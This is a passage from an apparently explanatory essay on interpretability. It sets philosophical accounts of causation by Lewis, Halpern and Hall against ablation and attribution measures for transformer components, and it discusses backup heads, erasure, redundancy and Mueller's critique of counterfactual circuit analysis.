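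In another network, a head writes +1.0 to the answer's logit, and a later neuron responds by writing −1.0. The answer's logit is 0 with or without the head, so the answer beats a rival at −0.5 either way. If the experimenter removes the head but holds the neuron at −1.0, the logit drops to −1.0 and the answer loses. The definition therefore counts the head as a cause of the win, even though the head only cancelled a reduction that it had triggered.

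Lewis's chains have a similar weakness. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, even though the hiker would have survived without it. In the same way, a head whose output triggers its own cancellation would count as a cause of the network's final output.

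Halpern proposes discounting an imagined situation if it is less normal than what happened. This helps with the bodyguard case, but it is hard to apply to a network. An eraser that runs with nothing to erase is abnormal, but on the same prompt, so is a backup that stays inactive when the main heads are missing. A rule that excluded the first situation would need a further reason to allow the second.

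A simpler way to separate the two cases is to count everything a component caused in the intact run, as the signed paths of an attribution graph do. A's credit is then 0.3 in the erasure network and 1.0 in the backup network. This method assumes that a component with zero output is doing nothing. But the outputs of the two toy networks differ only by a constant, so someone could describe C's zero output in the backup network as a constant +0.7 that A cancels, which would reduce A's credit there to 0.3.

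### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that no single definition can handle all such cases, because the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps bring about the effect. He holds that production is transitive, that it works through a continuous series of intermediate steps, and that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Dependence has none of these features, but unlike production, it allows an absence to be a cause or an effect.

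Attribution and ablation match this distinction fairly well. Suppose a researcher deletes the dormant component C from the backup network. A's direct effect stays at 1.0, because A writes the same output whether or not a substitute is available. A's ablation effect rises from 0.3 to 1.0, although A and its path to the logit have not changed. This fits the distinction because deleting a dormant component should not change what A produces, but it can change how much the network depends on A.

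The two relations conflict most clearly in what Hall calls double prevention, where an event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. For example, when negative head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses a word, it causes head 11.10 to suppress that word less, which helps the word. The effect of ablating 10.7 includes this help, but the direct effect of 10.7 does not, because the help is counted in 11.10's contribution.

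Direct attribution only partly describes how the network produces the answer, because it covers only the last step. The S-inhibition heads help produce the answer by steering the name movers, but they contribute little to it directly. An attribution graph traces more of the process, though not the effects that pass through the parts it freezes.

Not everyone accepts Hall's distinction. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is one kind of causal stuff with two levels of discourse about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts is a complete analysis, but that some help to distinguish useful concepts such as total, direct and actual cause. The dispute has few practical consequences for a researcher studying a transformer, because the whole mechanism is available and they can calculate both what a head wrote and what would change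 without it.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this philosophy to interpretability. He argues that researchers assume the counterfactual theory of causation without allowing for its known faults, which bias their results in predictable ways.

Single interventions miss redundant causes. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, as distinct from overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes act at once. In a case of overdetermination, two neurons might each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its ceiling, so that removing either one barely changes that activation. He thinks pre-emption is easier to uncover, because a researcher can ablate a component already found and look for others that now matter.

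Mueller also says that simple ablations would find the main component in cases of pre-emption and miss only the backup. This holds when repair is partial. If the backup fully replaces the main component, ablating the main component has no effect and the search misses both. Even partial repair can push the main component well down the list, as it did with name mover 9.9.

The other fault is that dependence doesn't always carry along a chain, as the hiker example shows. A circuit may contain strong links from one component to a second and from the second to the output, even though the first has almost no effect on the output. Mueller expects dependence to carry through reliably only at a bottleneck, a point that all the information must pass through. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but single heads and neurons usually are not.

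Mueller advises researchers to read each link in a circuit as a local claim and to keep some components that matter only to other components. His example is a published circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller searched for what activates that feature, rather than for what affects the final prediction. He found features for individual numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the next and for increasing sequences in the one after. The search also returned a feature for numbers inside citation marks, which may reflect the dataset more than the mechanism. Keeping every local link would make the circuit too large to read.

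He recommends activating components as well as ablating them to catch redundancy, and testing combinations where practical. He argues that missing even a few components matters because some kinds of behavior may be encoded more redundantly than others, so the omissions would not be random. He also argues that these puzzles, which concern events that either happen or don't, still apply to a network's effects, which come in degrees. Even with such effects, one component can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff to the effects, which turns the result back into a list of causes and non-causes.

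Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient if researchers interpret them correctly, because counterfactuals that are hard to obtain in medicine are easy to obtain in a network. One alternative he considers is that a cause transfers some conserved quantity to its effect, but he wonders what that quantity would be in a transformer. The sum of contributions to a logit is not conserved, because a later component can cancel an earlier contribution.

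He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected most shared effects to be additive, so that each component would still have some effect of its own. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later identified in GPT-2 small are closer to such a case, though GPT-2 small is not a large model.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point about negative results. A component may still have a role in a behavior that persists after an intervention on it, because another sufficient cause may have acted alongside it. The paper adds that cognitive neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they disrupt part of the brain with magnetic pulses, and it does not treat this as a reason to give up interventions.

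Halpern's definition treats overdetermination differently from pre-emption. Suppose lightning and a dropped match were each enough to burn down a forest. If we hold the match at its actual value and remove the lightning, the forest still burns, so neither is a cause alone, and only the two together count as a cause. Similarly, when two heads are both active and each is sufficient, freezing one doesn't isolate the effect of the other. Earlier versions of the definition allow a researcher to treat the match as if it had not been dropped, which corresponds to ablating one head before testing the other.

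The result can also change with the choice of variables. If the model of the fire includes variables for whether lightning alone, the match alone or both started it, the lightning becomes a cause by itself, since it was part of how the fire happened. Halpern considers this a feature of his definition. For a transformer, the answer can therefore depend on whether the analyst treats a layer, a head or a learned feature as one component.

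### Which measure to trust for each mechanism

If a backup was dormant until the main component was removed, ablation understates what the main component did. The name movers wrote most of the answer in GPT-2 small, so their attribution of 2.52 describes the intact run better than their ablation effect of 0.28. Only the intact run can show whether a backup was dormant, and in GPT-2 small the evidence is mixed. Several of the documented backups were already weak name movers, so they contributed to the intact run too.

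If a later component erases part of what an earlier one writes, direct attribution overstates the earlier component's net contribution. Ablation gives the net contribution in the erasure network, but only because the eraser responds in proportion to its input. Suppose instead that A and B each write 1.0 and an eraser removes whatever exceeds 1.2, so the output is 1.2. Removing A alone leaves 1.0, so its ablation effect is 0.2, and B's is the same. These effects add up to 0.4, but removing both components would lower the output by 1.2. Ablating them one at a time therefore understates their joint contribution, even though the network has no backup component.

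Any part of the gap that comes from normalisation is caused by the ablation and isn't evidence of redundancy in the network. Researchers can remove that part by freezing the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching to keep the model closer to its normal state.

Most real cases combine these mechanisms, including the name movers in GPT-2 small. Some of the 2.52 offset suppression that the name movers had themselves triggered, and some of the difference between 2.52 and 0.28 comes from replacement that the intact network never needed. Neither number is therefore the name movers' exact net contribution. Separating the two effects requires measuring each later component's contribution before and after the ablation.

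### What the measurement is for

To explain one output, a researcher should start from what the components wrote in that run, then look for later components that cancelled some of it. An ablation effect near zero is weak evidence that a component did not contribute to the output. The researcher can check the explanation with a test that freezes the suspected backups but not the suspected erasers.

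Ablation is the right measure for predicting what will happen when someone prunes or otherwise disables a head, since the later components will respond to the pruning as they do to the ablation. The test should copy the planned change as closely as possible, because Pythia-410M repaired much less of the damage from quantisation than from ablation. Adding up the effects of single ablations can underestimate the combined damage. Ablating the name movers and backups together, for example, does about twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A large ablation effect also does not show where to edit a model. Mueller cites earlier work which found that the components with the largest effects were not the best places to change a model's knowledge.

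Finding a circuit needs less precision, because the researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs in it. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair seldom changes this decision, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stay at the top even after a large proportional reduction. If the cutoff is 0.1 logits and the network repairs 70 percent of every effect, a component with an effect of 2.0 logits falls to 0.6 and stays in, while one with an effect of 0.3 falls to 0.09 and drops out. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components can be wrongly included or excluded when repair varies between components, and that on some narrow tasks repair is complete or more than complete.

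Those exceptions matter because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks. On the indirect object task, the three smaller Pythia models fully compensated for a 0.8-logit loss, so a search by ablation could have rejected the heads that supplied the answer. Starting from attribution avoids this error but misses heads that only prepare information for other heads. A search therefore needs both measures, plus joint ablations to find the backups. Whether the backups belong in the final circuit depends on its use. A circuit that leaves out dormant backups can explain the intact run, but it won't predict what the model does once the main heads are removed.
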